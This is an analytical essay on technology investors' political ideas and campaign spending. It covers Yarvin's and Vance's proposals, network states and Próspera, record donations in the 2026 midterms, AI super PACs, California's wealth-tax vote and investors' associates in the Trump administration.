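Andreessen wrote *It's Time to Build* (2020) for a general audience in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic, when New York hospitals were asking for rain ponchos to use as medical gowns. He blamed the shortages on inertia, a lack of will, and established companies that use regulation to keep out newcomers. He asked conservatives to fight crony capitalism, and challenged the left to prove that the public sector could build better hospitals, schools and housing, perhaps starting with the health service for military veterans. He also wanted ten new nuclear reactors, then a hundred. A venture capitalist gains when more gets built, but most of these requests could appear in either party's platform, and none would change the constitution.

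JD Vance made a very different proposal in 2021 while running for the Senate in Ohio. On the podcast *Jack Murphy Live*, he mentioned Yarvin and the idea of abolishing the administrative state, the permanent agencies that carry out federal law. He said he was sympathetic, but that another option was to "seize the administrative state for our own purposes". WBUR's *JD Vance and the rise of the 'New Right'* (2024) broadcast the recording, in which he advised Trump to fire "every single mid-level bureaucrat" and "replace them with our people". Vance said that if the courts tried to stop him, Trump should answer as Andrew Jackson supposedly did in 1832, that the chief justice had made his ruling and could now try to enforce it. Historians doubt that Jackson ever said this.

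Vance, who later became vice president, gave his advice in a few sentences, but it is more concrete than most of the essays. It specifies which officials to dismiss, the order of events and how to respond to the obvious legal obstacle. Unlike Yarvin's proposals, it would keep the agencies, with new staff, as well as Congress and elections. Much would depend on the courts, though, since a president who ignored their rulings on dismissals could ignore them on other matters.

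Yarvin then set out a plan for a second Trump presidency in *The butterfly revolution* (2022), published in his newsletter, Gray Mirror. He wanted to give "absolute sovereignty" to a single organisation, with roughly the powers the Allies held in occupied Germany and Japan in 1945. Before the election, Trump's circle would build a disciplined party with experts in every important field. Yarvin compares this party to a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly when it takes office. Trump would act only as chairman of the board and would choose an experienced chief executive, on television, by the day of his inauguration.

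Under Yarvin's plan, the chief executive would govern without interference from Congress or the courts, and would probably take over state and local governments too. He would close most important institutions, public and private, and replace them. Yarvin insisted that this could be legal, because the Constitution puts the president in charge of the executive branch and the voters would have chosen a change of regime. If officials resisted, Trump would call his supporters into the streets at the start of his term. *Reboot Revealed Elon Musks CEO Dictator Playbook*, from Duran's newsletter The Nerd Reich, quotes a further passage about seizing journalism, universities and social media.

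Of all these texts, this essay most resembles a joint plan, since Yarvin names an aim and assigns roles. But the people he assigned them to had not agreed to play them. Yarvin calls the scenario a fantasy and says it "is not going to happen" because Trump lacks the nerve and the ability, though he adds that someone worthy should do it. The essay is good evidence of what Yarvin wanted in April 2022, but much weaker evidence of what any investor wanted.

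### New territories and a manifesto, 2022–2023

Three months later Srinivasan published *The Network State*, which turned his speech into a sequence of steps. A founder gathers people online around one moral principle, such as giving up sugar. The members learn to act together, for example by bargaining as a group, and build trust by meeting in person. They then pool money to buy flats, houses or whole villages in different countries, and link them through the internet and a shared cryptocurrency. A public census shows the group's membership, income and land. Eventually an existing government recognises the group as a state.

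Most of this is legal almost anywhere, since people may form clubs and buy land. The last step, recognition, is difficult because it depends on governments that have little reason to grant it. Without recognition, the members remain subject to the laws of every country where they own a building.

Investors have had more success with charter cities, zones with their own laws inside an existing country. The economist Paul Romer popularised the idea in 2009. In 2013 Honduras amended its constitution to permit such zones, and an American company founded Próspera on the island of Roatán under the new rules. Próspera's backers include Pronomos Capital, the fund that Duran links to Thiel, Andreessen and Srinivasan. The zone is subject to Honduran criminal law but has its own taxes, civil law and arbitration centre. Businesses there can choose to follow the regulations of an approved foreign country.

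Próspera's legal position is weak in Honduras and unsettled abroad. The Honduran Congress repealed the law behind the zones in April 2022, and the Supreme Court ruled in September 2024 that they were unconstitutional. The company argues that Honduras guaranteed its rights for fifty years, and it has kept operating. It is also seeking almost $11 billion from Honduras through an arbitration tribunal at the World Bank's investment disputes centre. In February 2025 the tribunal rejected Honduras's argument that the company should have gone to the local courts first. The party that created the zones regained the presidency in January 2026, but a new president cannot reverse a Supreme Court ruling alone.

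A new city can also operate under existing government. Andreessen and Hoffman, who support opposite parties, both invested in California Forever, a company that wants to build a city north-east of San Francisco. Its residents would vote in American elections and live under California law.

Andreessen returned to political writing in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth and that free markets are the best way to develop it. He calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and says it has supporters on the left and the right. He lists "statism, authoritarianism, collectivism, central planning, socialism" among his enemies and wants strong liberal democracies that can defend themselves against autocratic rivals.

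Critics have scrutinised the sources Andreessen cites. The phrase "techno-capital machine" comes from Nick Land, a British philosopher who helped found neoreaction. Andreessen also adapts a passage from the Futurist manifesto of Filippo Marinetti, who later helped write the founding programme of Italian fascism. Andreessen's closing list of more than fifty "patron saints" includes both men, but it also includes the pacifist Bertrand Russell and the mathematician Ada Lovelace, and it leaves out Yarvin.

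In the manifesto, Andreessen demands that governments and activists stop slowing technology down, but he offers no design for a government. He says a sixty-year campaign against progress has gone by names including "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety". He also says that delaying artificial intelligence will cause deaths, and that allowing these preventable deaths is "a form of murder". His firm invests in artificial intelligence companies, so his beliefs on this subject match his business interest.

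### Yarvin's links to the investors

The best-documented link between Yarvin and the investors is financial. In 2013 Yarvin co-founded Tlon, which develops a decentralised computer network called Urbit, and Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, invested in the company. Thiel had already given $100,000 to John Burnham, another co-founder, in 2011. The investment does not show that Thiel agreed with Yarvin's blog, because venture firms back many founders whose politics their partners ignore. But it suggests that the blog did not put him off, even though Yarvin had written there about racial differences in IQ, in what he later described to Pogue as a spirit of "open inquiry".

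Yarvin claimed a closer relationship in private. In 2016 he told Milo Yiannopoulos, then a writer for the right-wing site Breitbart, that he had been "coaching Thiel" and had watched the presidential election results at Thiel's house. "He's fully enlightened," Yarvin wrote, "just plays it very carefully." BuzzFeed News published the exchange in 2017. Yarvin did not expect the public to read it, so it was probably not a publicity stunt, but he may still have been boasting to a fellow writer. Nobody has produced a statement from Thiel confirming Yarvin's account.

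Thiel told The Atlantic in 2023 that he did not think Yarvin's ideas would "work", though he found him an "interesting and powerful" historian. Andreessen has spoken approvingly of Yarvin, according to the New York Times, but posted on X in 2025 that one can read "Yarvin without becoming a monarchist". Neither man answered CNN's requests for comment that year.

Accounts of Yarvin's relationship with Vance conflict. Pogue, who met both at a conference in 2021, wrote that they were friends, that Vance openly cited Yarvin as an influence, and that both men attended a private dinner there. An adviser to Vance told CNN that the two had met "like once". According to The Independent, Yarvin wrote in July 2024 that he had "barely even met" Vance and called him a "random normie politician". The Independent adds that Vance had found Yarvin's philosophy "too pessimistic" when he discussed it in 2021.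 A single dinner would be consistent with the adviser's account but would not make them friends in the usual sense, so either Pogue overstated the relationship or the two men have since played it down.

The denials are narrower than they may seem. Thiel calls Yarvin's ideas impractical, which is different from calling them wrong. Andreessen denies that reading Yarvin makes someone a monarchist. The adviser denies that Vance knows Yarvin well, but people can take ideas from someone they have met once or never met. Andreessen's printed opposition to authoritarianism is better evidence of his distance from Yarvin than his remark on X.

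### From reading a programme to carrying it out

Reading Yarvin shows only that an investor has come across his ideas. To conclude that the investor is carrying out Yarvin's programme, we would also need to know that he agreed with it, decided to act on it, and acted differently as a result. Many economists have read Marx closely without wanting a revolution, and someone who does want one may never do anything to bring it about.

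There is good evidence that some of Yarvin's language reached politicians. Vance named him just before advising Trump to fire officials. At a campaign event that Pogue attended, a voter asked Blake Masters, a former Thiel employee running for the Senate in Arizona with Thiel's money, how he would drain the swamp. Masters replied that "one of my friends" had an acronym, RAGE, and spelled it out to cheers. According to The Bulwark, an unnamed DOGE adviser later told the Washington Post that Yarvin had given the "most crisp articulation" of that project.

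However, the mass dismissals proposed in these examples are the least distinctive part of Yarvin's programme, and a politician could have arrived at the idea without reading him. American presidents regularly filled government posts with their supporters until Congress began to protect civil servants' jobs in 1883. Conservatives have complained about unelected officials for decades. In October 2020, before Vance's podcast interview, Trump signed an order known as Schedule F that would have made many policy officials easier to dismiss. Joe Biden revoked it three months later.

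Proposals peculiar to Yarvin provide a stronger test of his influence. Few other people want a president to retire to the role of chairman while an appointed executive governs, or want to abolish elected state governments and close Harvard and the New York Times. If investors began to fund or argue for these proposals, Yarvin's influence would be the obvious explanation. None of the proposals appears in the texts by Thiel, Srinivasan and Andreessen or in Vance's advice.

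Investors can also influence the writers they read. Yarvin has cited Thiel's 2009 essay, and both men drew on an older libertarian literature that was already hostile to democracy. Pogue discusses Thiel's ties after 2016 to the New Right, the loose group of nationalist and anti-liberal writers around Vance and Yarvin. He thinks it is as accurate to say that the group influenced Thiel as to say that Thiel directed it. This fits Domhoff's view that the rich listen to experts who argue for what they already want.

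Yarvin does not think that anyone has carried out his programme. Kofman's *Curtis Yarvin’s Plot Against America*, a 2025 New Yorker profile, reports that he dismissed the opening months of Trump's second term as a "vibes coup" and expected a backlash. His disappointment is weak evidence of his influence, because he wants all power to change hands at once and would call anything less a failure, even if officials had borrowed half of his ideas.

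### Where the proposals conflict

These investors and writers disagree about whether to leave the state or take control of it. Thiel in 2009 and Srinivasan in 2013 both advised technologists to stay out of politics and build alternatives. Yarvin once similarly told his followers to avoid activism and design "new architectures of exit". By 2022 he wanted a party that would win as many offices as possible, and Thiel had spent more than $10 million supporting Vance and Masters. In 2023 Srinivasan was planning to take over San Francisco's politics.

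The investors may have changed their minds after exit proved harder than they had hoped. Duran sees exit and capture as parts of one strategy. He told WBUR that the investors expect some kind of collapse and are preparing both to seize power and to set up new forms of government afterwards. The connection may be more ordinary. A charter city like Próspera exists only while its host country's legislature and courts allow it, so people who invest in leaving politics gain a strong interest in who wins elections. Trump's promise in 2023 to build up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land gave such investors a reason to care about American elections too. These interests would be enough to explain the move from exit to capture, even without a joint plan.

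Their positions on the size of the state also conflict. Thiel objected to "way more government" in 2009, when his company Palantir was already selling software to intelligence agencies. A smaller state might still buy a lot of software, especially to replace clerks, but it would not need to spend as much on weapons and satellites. Karp and Zamiska ask technology companies to serve a strong national government. Andreessen attacks central planning in the manifesto but also wants American military power to grow. These positions are consistent only if "small government" means fewer regulators and welfare programmes without cuts to the defence budget.

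Monarchy and free markets are harder to reconcile. Andreessen relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central authority can collect the knowledge scattered among millions of people. On that view, a national chief executive with absolute power would fail for the same reason as a Soviet planner. Yarvin answers that order has to come first. In a passage that Commonweal quotes, he argues that a libertarian like him can support martial law because thieves threaten his property more than the government does. His patchwork would at least have made rulers compete for residents, but in the butterfly essay a single ruler governs the whole country, there are no shareholders, and only the chairman who appointed him can remove him.

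The politicians and the investors also wanted different things from the technology industry. Andreessen describes technology as universal and indifferent to national origin. Vance called the large technology companies "enemies of Western civilization" and blamed their products for an epidemic of depression. Masters wanted to slash legal immigration and regulate the companies the way the government once regulated telephone networks. Thiel, a director of Facebook's parent company until early 2022, funded both Vance's and Masters's campaigns.

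Ian Ward, a Politico reporter who covers the American right, told WBUR that the New Right's core is perhaps 100 or 200 people. He said they agreed that what liberals call progress is decline, and that Trump was the best available weapon against it. He found that they had no "unified affirmative program" and argued a good deal about what one should contain.

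## How much have they spent on elections, and what did it win?

Elon Musk spent about half a billion dollars on the 2026 midterm elections, and his party lost both chambers of Congress. No donor other than a candidate had ever spent so much on one election. Campaign spending is better documented than friendships or private messages, but it is harder to tell what a donor hoped to get or whether the money changed the result.

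### The largest donors since 2022

The amounts below are in millions of dollars. The 2022 figures come from a Washington Post analysis reproduced in Visual Capitalist's *Visualized*. The 2024 figures come from the research group OpenSecrets, as reported in Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election*. For 2026, Cameron's *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (2026) gives OpenSecrets' figures for five people, based on filings through 14 October. A dash means the donor has no figure in that year's list, though they may still have given many millions.

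| Donor | Source of fortune | Party | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | | | | | |
| Elon Musk | Tesla, SpaceX | Republican | — | 291.5 | 445.5 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Facebook, Asana | Democratic | — | 50.7 | — |
| Marc Andreessen | Venture capital | Leans Republican | — | tenth, below 50.7 | 25 to Leading the Future |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Cryptocurrency exchange FTX | Democratic | 39 | — | — |
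| Larry Ellison | Oracle | Republican | 31 | — | — |
| Peter Thiel | PayPal, Palantir | Republican | 30 | — | — |
| **Other industries** | | | | | |
| Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein | Shipping supplies | Republican | 70 | 143.5 | 142 |
| Jeff and Janine Yass | Securities trading | Republican | 48 | 101.1 | 109 |
| Timothy Mellon | Inherited banking fortune | Republican | 33 | 197 | — |
| Kenneth Griffin | Hedge fund | Republican | 66 | 108.4 | — |
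| Miriam Adelson | Casinos | Republican | — | 148.3 | 66.1 |
| George Soros | Hedge fund | Democratic | 129 | — | — |
| Michael Bloomberg | Financial information | Democratic | — | 64.3 | 57.9 |

In 2022 Bankman-Fried, Ellison and Thiel gave $100 million between them, about a fifth of what the ten largest donors gave. Musk accounts for most of the growth in giving since then. Six donors or couples gave at least $100 million in 2024, all to Republicans, according to Meyers's *Elon Musk Tops List of 2024 Political Donors*. Musk was the only one of the six who had made his money in technology. The next technology donor on the list was Moskovitz, a Democrat, who gave about a quarter as much as Mellon. Thiel, who is central to most accounts of a plan, said in 2023 that he would not donate in the 2024 campaign.

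Moskovitz was not unusual among technology donors before Musk arrived. In *Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted*, Brice and Rapp (2024) examined federal records from 2020 to September 2024 and found that Moskovitz and Reid Hoffman had each given Democrats more than $55 million. Thiel, Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ranked behind them. The records omit money that passes through companies and nonprofit groups, so these totals are minimums.

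Soros is absent from the 2024 list partly because it ranks individuals. A fund he finances gave $60 million to a Democratic super PAC that year, as the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk tops list of 2024 donors as worries grow* noted, but the list does not count that money as his. The same problem affects a comparison in Gioino's *After topping 2024's donor list* (2026), in which Musk gave federal political groups $427 million in about eighteen months, while Soros has given $243 million of his own money since 1979.

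News organisations still disagree about Musk's total for 2026. The New York Times, which counted both state and federal filings, had reached $474 million by the eve of the election (Stanciuc, 2026, *'I've done enough'*). Committee reports filed in early December raised the figure again. Bloomberg put it at $486 million (Political Wire, 2026, *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs*), and CNBC at $515 million (Porter, 2026, *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed*). Porter adds that Musk's super PAC refunded $20 million to him after the vote, and this may account for some of the gap.

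Musk's spending is hard to total partly because he gave through several entities, including a company called United States of America Inc. and a trust. Cameron reports that filings listed only about $110 million under his own name by mid-October, a quarter of what OpenSecrets attributed to him.

By any of these counts, Musk gave more than Trump's own super PAC spent. *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks of the Midterms* (Greenwood, 2026) puts the super PAC's spending at about $471 million. But Musk's contribution was small relative to his wealth. Cameron calls him a near-trillionaire, and half a billion dollars is about 0.05 per cent of a trillion, the same share as $100 for a household with $200,000 in savings and property.

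### Why a donor can give without limit

The law treats giving money to a candidate differently from spending money independently to help one. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress cap contributions to candidates because a large gift might be made in exchange for political favors. It did not let Congress cap independent spending, which it regarded as the spender's own speech. *Citizens United* (2010) gave companies and trade unions the same freedom, reasoning that independent spending does not cause corruption.

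Super PACs arose more directly from *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided two months later. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to a group that only spends independently, so the government could not cap those gifts. Billionaires could buy their own advertisements before 2010, but *SpeechNow* let them pool unlimited sums in groups run by professional staff.

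Coordinating with candidates is banned, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) defines coordination as acting in cooperation or consultation with a campaign, or at its request. But in 2024 the FEC decided that door-to-door canvassing did not count, and Musk's America PAC then did much of Trump's canvassing in the contested states.

On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down another restriction, the caps on what political parties could spend in coordination with their candidates, by six votes to three in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). Parties could already spend without limit on their own. The caps had limited a national committee's coordinated spending to between $130,600 and about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate, depending on the state, and to at most $130,600 for a House candidate. JD Vance helped bring the case in 2022, when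 he was running for the Senate. By the time it reached the Court, he was vice president, the administration agreed with the challengers, and Democratic committees defended the caps.

The Court's reasoning matters more for large donors than the caps themselves. Congress may restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of money for official acts (quid pro quo corruption) or the appearance of it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that reducing donors' influence, access or a politician's gratitude "is not a constitutionally permissible objective", according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026). He thought it was enough that the remaining rules limit gifts to candidates, require disclosure, and bar donors from evading the limits by earmarking party gifts for a particular candidate. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan warned that parties could now serve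 as a second chequebook for campaigns, since donors can give up to $500,000 in all but only $7,000 to one candidate.

The ruling changes little for someone like Musk, who could already give a super PAC as much as he liked. It helps donors who give hundreds of thousands of dollars, because a party can now spend their money on advertisements planned with the candidate. In *What SCOTUS's Campaign Finance Ruling Means for Parties*, Greenwood suggests that most political spending could move from super PACs to party committees.

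### The Fairshake method

In 2024 cryptocurrency companies worked out how a single industry could use these freedoms. The exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz supplied most of the money for Fairshake, which raised roughly $200 million. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the group builds up a huge reserve, uses some of it to punish candidates who favour regulation the industry dislikes, and gives to allies and potential allies in both parties.

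Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running in California's Senate primary. Its Republican arm spent about $40 million in Ohio to unseat Sherrod Brown, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. Both candidates lost. Most of the advertisements did not mention cryptocurrency, which few voters cared about.

Neither defeat is good evidence that the money worked. Porter was already behind Adam Schiff, the eventual winner. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump carried by eleven, so he did better than his party. Fairshake's very high success rate is also weak evidence, because many of the candidates it supported were running in seats that their party always wins.

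Fairshake's larger effect may be on politicians it never attacked. Economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan (2013) modelled an interest group that offers a candidate money for cooperating and threatens to fund the opponent otherwise. If the candidate believes the threat and gives in, the group never has to carry it out, so public records would contain a small donation or none and understate the group's influence. Fairshake's reserve worked as this kind of threat, and spending $40 million in Ohio made it believable.

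### The AI industry's copy, and its rival

Leading the Future applied the method to artificial intelligence. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Like Fairshake, it has an arm for each party. Its donors want light regulation under one national law that would override state AI laws. The industry argues that fifty different sets of rules would slow its work and help China, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*.

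The cryptocurrency firms had faced no opponent with comparable money, but the AI industry split. A second network, Public First, appeared a few months after Leading the Future to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. One of its major backers is Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI. Sledge reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself, and that the company gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Such a gift can still help a campaign indirectly if it pays for work that other donors would otherwise have had to fund.

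The two networks backed opposite sides in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. The Manhattan district votes so heavily Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to win the seat. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future chose to make an example of him and spent more than $8.1 million against him, Stan reports, while Public First spent about $15 million in his favour.

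Sledge counted $21.3 million in federal records for both networks together, compared with the other count of about $23 million. The two reporters probably included different affiliated committees and dates. On either count, two groups with an interest in one policy spent more on a single House primary than most Senate candidates raise.

Bores came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated the man it had attacked without getting a more sympathetic congressman. Its donors may have cared more about warning other state legislators. But that threat is weaker than Fairshake's was in 2024, because anyone thinking of writing a similar bill could also see that a rival network had offered Bores almost twice as much as his opponents spent to stop him.

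The race was the high point of the industry's campaign. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and, by late October, only $8.5 million on the general election. Sledge found that contested general-election races received just 5 per cent of their direct spending. He links the retreat to public anger about data centres and lost jobs, and suggests that the groups may have backed candidates in safe seats simply to gain a few allies in Congress who could block a bill. Molly White, a writer who runs the tracker Tech Influence Watch, counted $79 million in spending by AI super PACs in general across 68 House and Senate seats by the end of the election.

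### What happened in November 2026

The Democrats won the House, the Senate and, for the first time in sixteen years, a majority of governorships. Musk's most expensive defeat was in Texas, where the Republican attorney general, Ken Paxton, lost a Senate race to James Talarico. ABC News' *How Elon Musk is bankrolling GOP's hopes in Texas Senate race* (2026) put Musk's spending against Talarico at more than $150 million in mid-October, and Porter later wrote of "hundreds of millions". Hoffman, who like Musk had made an early fortune from PayPal, made his largest disclosed gifts of the cycle to help Talarico, according to Cameron.

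By the BBC's count, which Porter cites, 44 of the 106 candidates Musk supported lost. The other 62 won, but this is little evidence that his money helped unless we know how many would have won without it. At a New York Times conference after the vote, Musk said that he felt "pretty foolish" about the spending, but that the result might have been much worse without it. He also said that he would have spent less if he could go back. Fortune reported that he had earlier spent almost $25 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court race in 2025, which his candidate lost.

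Donors from other industries also backed losing candidates. Jeff Yass was the top backer of Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, who lost to Amy Acton by seven points.

The AI groups did little better. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, and that on the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had a little over $20 million.

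### California's wealth tax

Technology investors won their clearest victory in a California vote on their own taxes. Voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax on billionaires, by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent. *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* (Hong, 2026) reports that opponents contributed $378.4 million, including money for the related Propositions 41 and 42, and that supporters raised $33.5 million. *California Voters Reject Billionaire Tax After Tech-Backed Opposition* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Guardian figure of nearly $425 million for the opposition.

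Sergey Brin gave $102 million to Building a Better California, a committee he had set up in January. Fortune estimated that he would have owed about $13 billion if the tax had passed, so the $102 million was worth spending if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by 0.8 of a percentage point.

It is unclear whether the money decided the vote. A swing of three points would have reversed the result, and a campaign this large might easily achieve that. But the opponents also had the support of Governor Gavin Newsom, who said that a tax in one state would drive away rich residents and their businesses and that he preferred a national one. San Francisco's Democratic committee opposed the measure by 17 votes to 4, although the state party supported it. Voters who trusted these Democrats might have opposed the tax even with little advertising.

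The donors also won when voters passed Proposition 42, which Hong says could block future taxes on income and assets. The healthcare workers' union behind the wealth tax intends to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026).

### What campaign money buys

Winning candidates usually spend more than losing ones, but that is partly because donors prefer to give to likely winners. The economist Steven Levitt (1994) tried to correct for this by comparing House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so that their personal qualities stayed much the same while their spending changed. He found that spending an extra $100,000, in 1990 prices, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote.

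Later experiments had similar results. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and left others alone. In general elections, contact had an average effect of about zero on people's choice of candidate. Early contact sometimes changed minds, but the effect had faded by election day. In another set of 59 experiments, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) showed advertisements to about 34,000 people. A typical advertisement moved a candidate's rating by a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale.

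Most voters in a general election know which party they prefer, and they hear from both sides. The 2024 presidential race fits this pattern. Trump's margin improved in all seven of the most contested states, where the campaigns and Musk concentrated their efforts, but by less than it did nationally. Heavy spending by both parties may have cancelled out, so a donor who stopped giving could still hurt his own side.

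Money has more room to sway voters in primaries and ballot measures, where they cannot rely on a party label and often know little about the choice. Kalla and Broockman found signs of persuasion in both. This helps explain why Leading the Future concentrated early on primaries, and it makes California a better investment than Texas. Spending in these contests still doesn't guarantee a win, as Public First's support for Bores showed.

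Donors can also gain from an election without changing its result. In an experiment, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a liberal group asking 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices that the people coming were donors, and others only that they lived in the district. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available to the donors. The donors were ordinary supporters, so the experiment probably understates the access a $25 million donor can expect.

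Donations that win meetings may not win votes, though. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder (2003) reviewed nearly forty studies of contributions and votes in Congress. About three-quarters of the results showed no significant effect, or an effect in the wrong direction. The studies mostly concerned donations of a few thousand dollars, before super PACs existed. They also covered bills that came to a vote, so they would miss a bill that a nervous legislator decided not to introduce. If Chamon and Kaplan are right about threats, a good part of Fairshake's influence would come from discouraging such bills, which is the hardest effect to measure.

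### A plan for the state, or particular interests?

The issue groups look like defenders of particular interests. Fairshake and Leading the Future each support politicians of both parties and ask them for rules that suit its own industry. Leading the Future mainly wants a federal law that overrules the states, which seems inconsistent with wanting to dissolve the national government. Its fight with Public First also shows that technology donors are divided by company and by opinion about AI.

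The campaign against Proposition 40 comes closer to a joint plan, because the donors pooled money in committees with the shared aim of avoiding a tax. They did so under their own names.

Musk's spending is harder to explain by self-interest alone. His companies sell to the government and answer to its regulators, and the Democrats have promised to investigate his ties to Trump when they take control of Congress in January. Half a billion dollars could be a reasonable price for avoiding an investigation. But he may also want Republicans to win. The Washington Post's study of the hundred richest Americans, summarised by FlowingData, found both motives among technology donors who moved right. They resented the Biden administration's policing of their industry and thought Republicans were closer to their libertarian ideals and their companies' interests.

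A donor with a plan to reshape government would care which Republicans won, so he would spend in primaries, where he could help a candidate who shares his aims beat a conventional one. Thiel's support for Vance and Blake Masters in 2022 fits that description better than anything Musk did in Texas, where he helped the party's nominee in a general election. But a plan that depended on Trump would also need a Republican Congress, which any loyal party donor would want too. Musk's gifts are therefore about as likely with a plan as without one, so they are weak evidence either way.

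Musk's behaviour since the defeat is slightly more informative, and counts a little against a plan. Within weeks he was regretting the expense and saying "I'm not MAGA". But he had also promised to do "a lot less" after 2024 and then gave more than ever, so the filings for 2027 and 2028 will be a better guide than his remarks.

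## Which of their associates took government posts, and which policies followed?

Trump brought two technology investors, Musk and Sacks, into his second administration, along with at least eight people who had worked with such investors or for their companies. Critics believe these appointments turned private ideas into public policy. Whether they are right depends on how unusual the appointments were and whether the investors then got the policies they wanted.

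### The appointments

| Person | Tie to technology investors | Post | Dates and last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD Vance | Worked for Thiel, who later backed his fund and his Senate race | Vice president | In office since January 2025 |
| Elon Musk | Investor himself | Head of DOGE | January to May 2025 |
| David Sacks | Investor himself; PayPal with Thiel and Musk | White House AI and crypto adviser | January 2025 to March 2026; now co-chairs the president's science council |
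| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Senior White House adviser on AI | January 2025 to June 2026 |
| Michael Kratsios | Chief of staff at Thiel Capital | Director of the White House science office | From March 2025; in post in March 2026 |
| Jim O'Neill | Ran Thiel's foundation | Deputy health secretary | June 2025 to February 2026 |
| Scott Kupor | Managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | From July 2025; in post in early 2026 |
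| Jacob Helberg | Adviser to Palantir | Under secretary of state for economic affairs | From October 2025; in post in early 2026 |
| Ken Howery | Co-founded PayPal and Founders Fund with Thiel | Ambassador to Denmark | From October 2025; in post in early 2026 |
| Michael Obadal | Director at Anduril | Under secretary of the Army | From September 2025; in post in early 2026 |
| Gregory Barbaccia | Worked at Palantir | Federal chief information officer | From January 2025; in post in early 2026 |

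Thiel has the most ties to people in the table, although he gave nothing to the 2024 campaign. *How Peter Thiel's network of right-wing techies* (Mathews, 2024) traces the connections through PayPal, his investment firms, his foundation and the *Stanford Review*, the student newspaper he founded in 1987. Some ties are much closer than others. Kratsios ran Thiel's office, while Sacks's link through the newspaper is that he once wrote for it. Thiel told Fortune that he no longer thought money mattered much in federal elections. His associates succeeded without his donations, which suggests that long acquaintance mattered more than recent donations.

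Several of them also had other routes into government. Kratsios and Howery had both served in Trump's first administration, Kratsios as deputy chief technology officer and Howery as ambassador to Sweden, so Trump was partly rehiring his own people. Not every candidate succeeded. Mathews noted reports that Trae Stephens, a partner at Founders Fund, was being considered for deputy secretary of defence, but Trump chose Stephen Feinberg, who had made his fortune in private equity.

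The investors' associates were strongest in technology policy, where Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios held the main White House posts in 2025. That group has since shrunk. Krishnan left to start an outside institution focused on AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). In October 2026 Trump made Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, the new AI czar and head of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer, would have been an unlikely pick for a cryptocurrency lobby. When he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2020, it sued Ripple, which later became one of Fairshake's main funders.

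Sacks has kept some influence from outside the White House staff. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser in September 2026, when he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". His firm, Craft Ventures, also has close links to Innovation Council Action, a campaign group that wants fewer rules for AI. In *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, Hashim (2026) cites company filings showing that two of the group's three directors are Craft executives and that the third appears to be the consultant who manages Vance's relations with donors. Directors have to agree to serve, so the filings are better evidence of a joint plan than a shared former employer would be, though the plan they point to is a narrow one about AI regulation.

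### JD Vance's path to the vice presidency

Vance's career is the clearest case of an investor helping someone for years before he had any power. Dwoskin and Zakrzewski reconstructed it from 17 interviews, many anonymous, in the Washington Post article *Inside the Powerful Peter Thiel Network That Anointed JD Vance*. In 2011 Vance heard Thiel speak at Yale Law School about technological stagnation and the waste of talent in prestigious careers. He later emailed Thiel about working in Silicon Valley, and an associate of Thiel helped him get a job at a biotechnology company. Vance asked Mithril Capital, one of Thiel's firms, to invest in the company. Mithril declined, but hired Vance in 2016.

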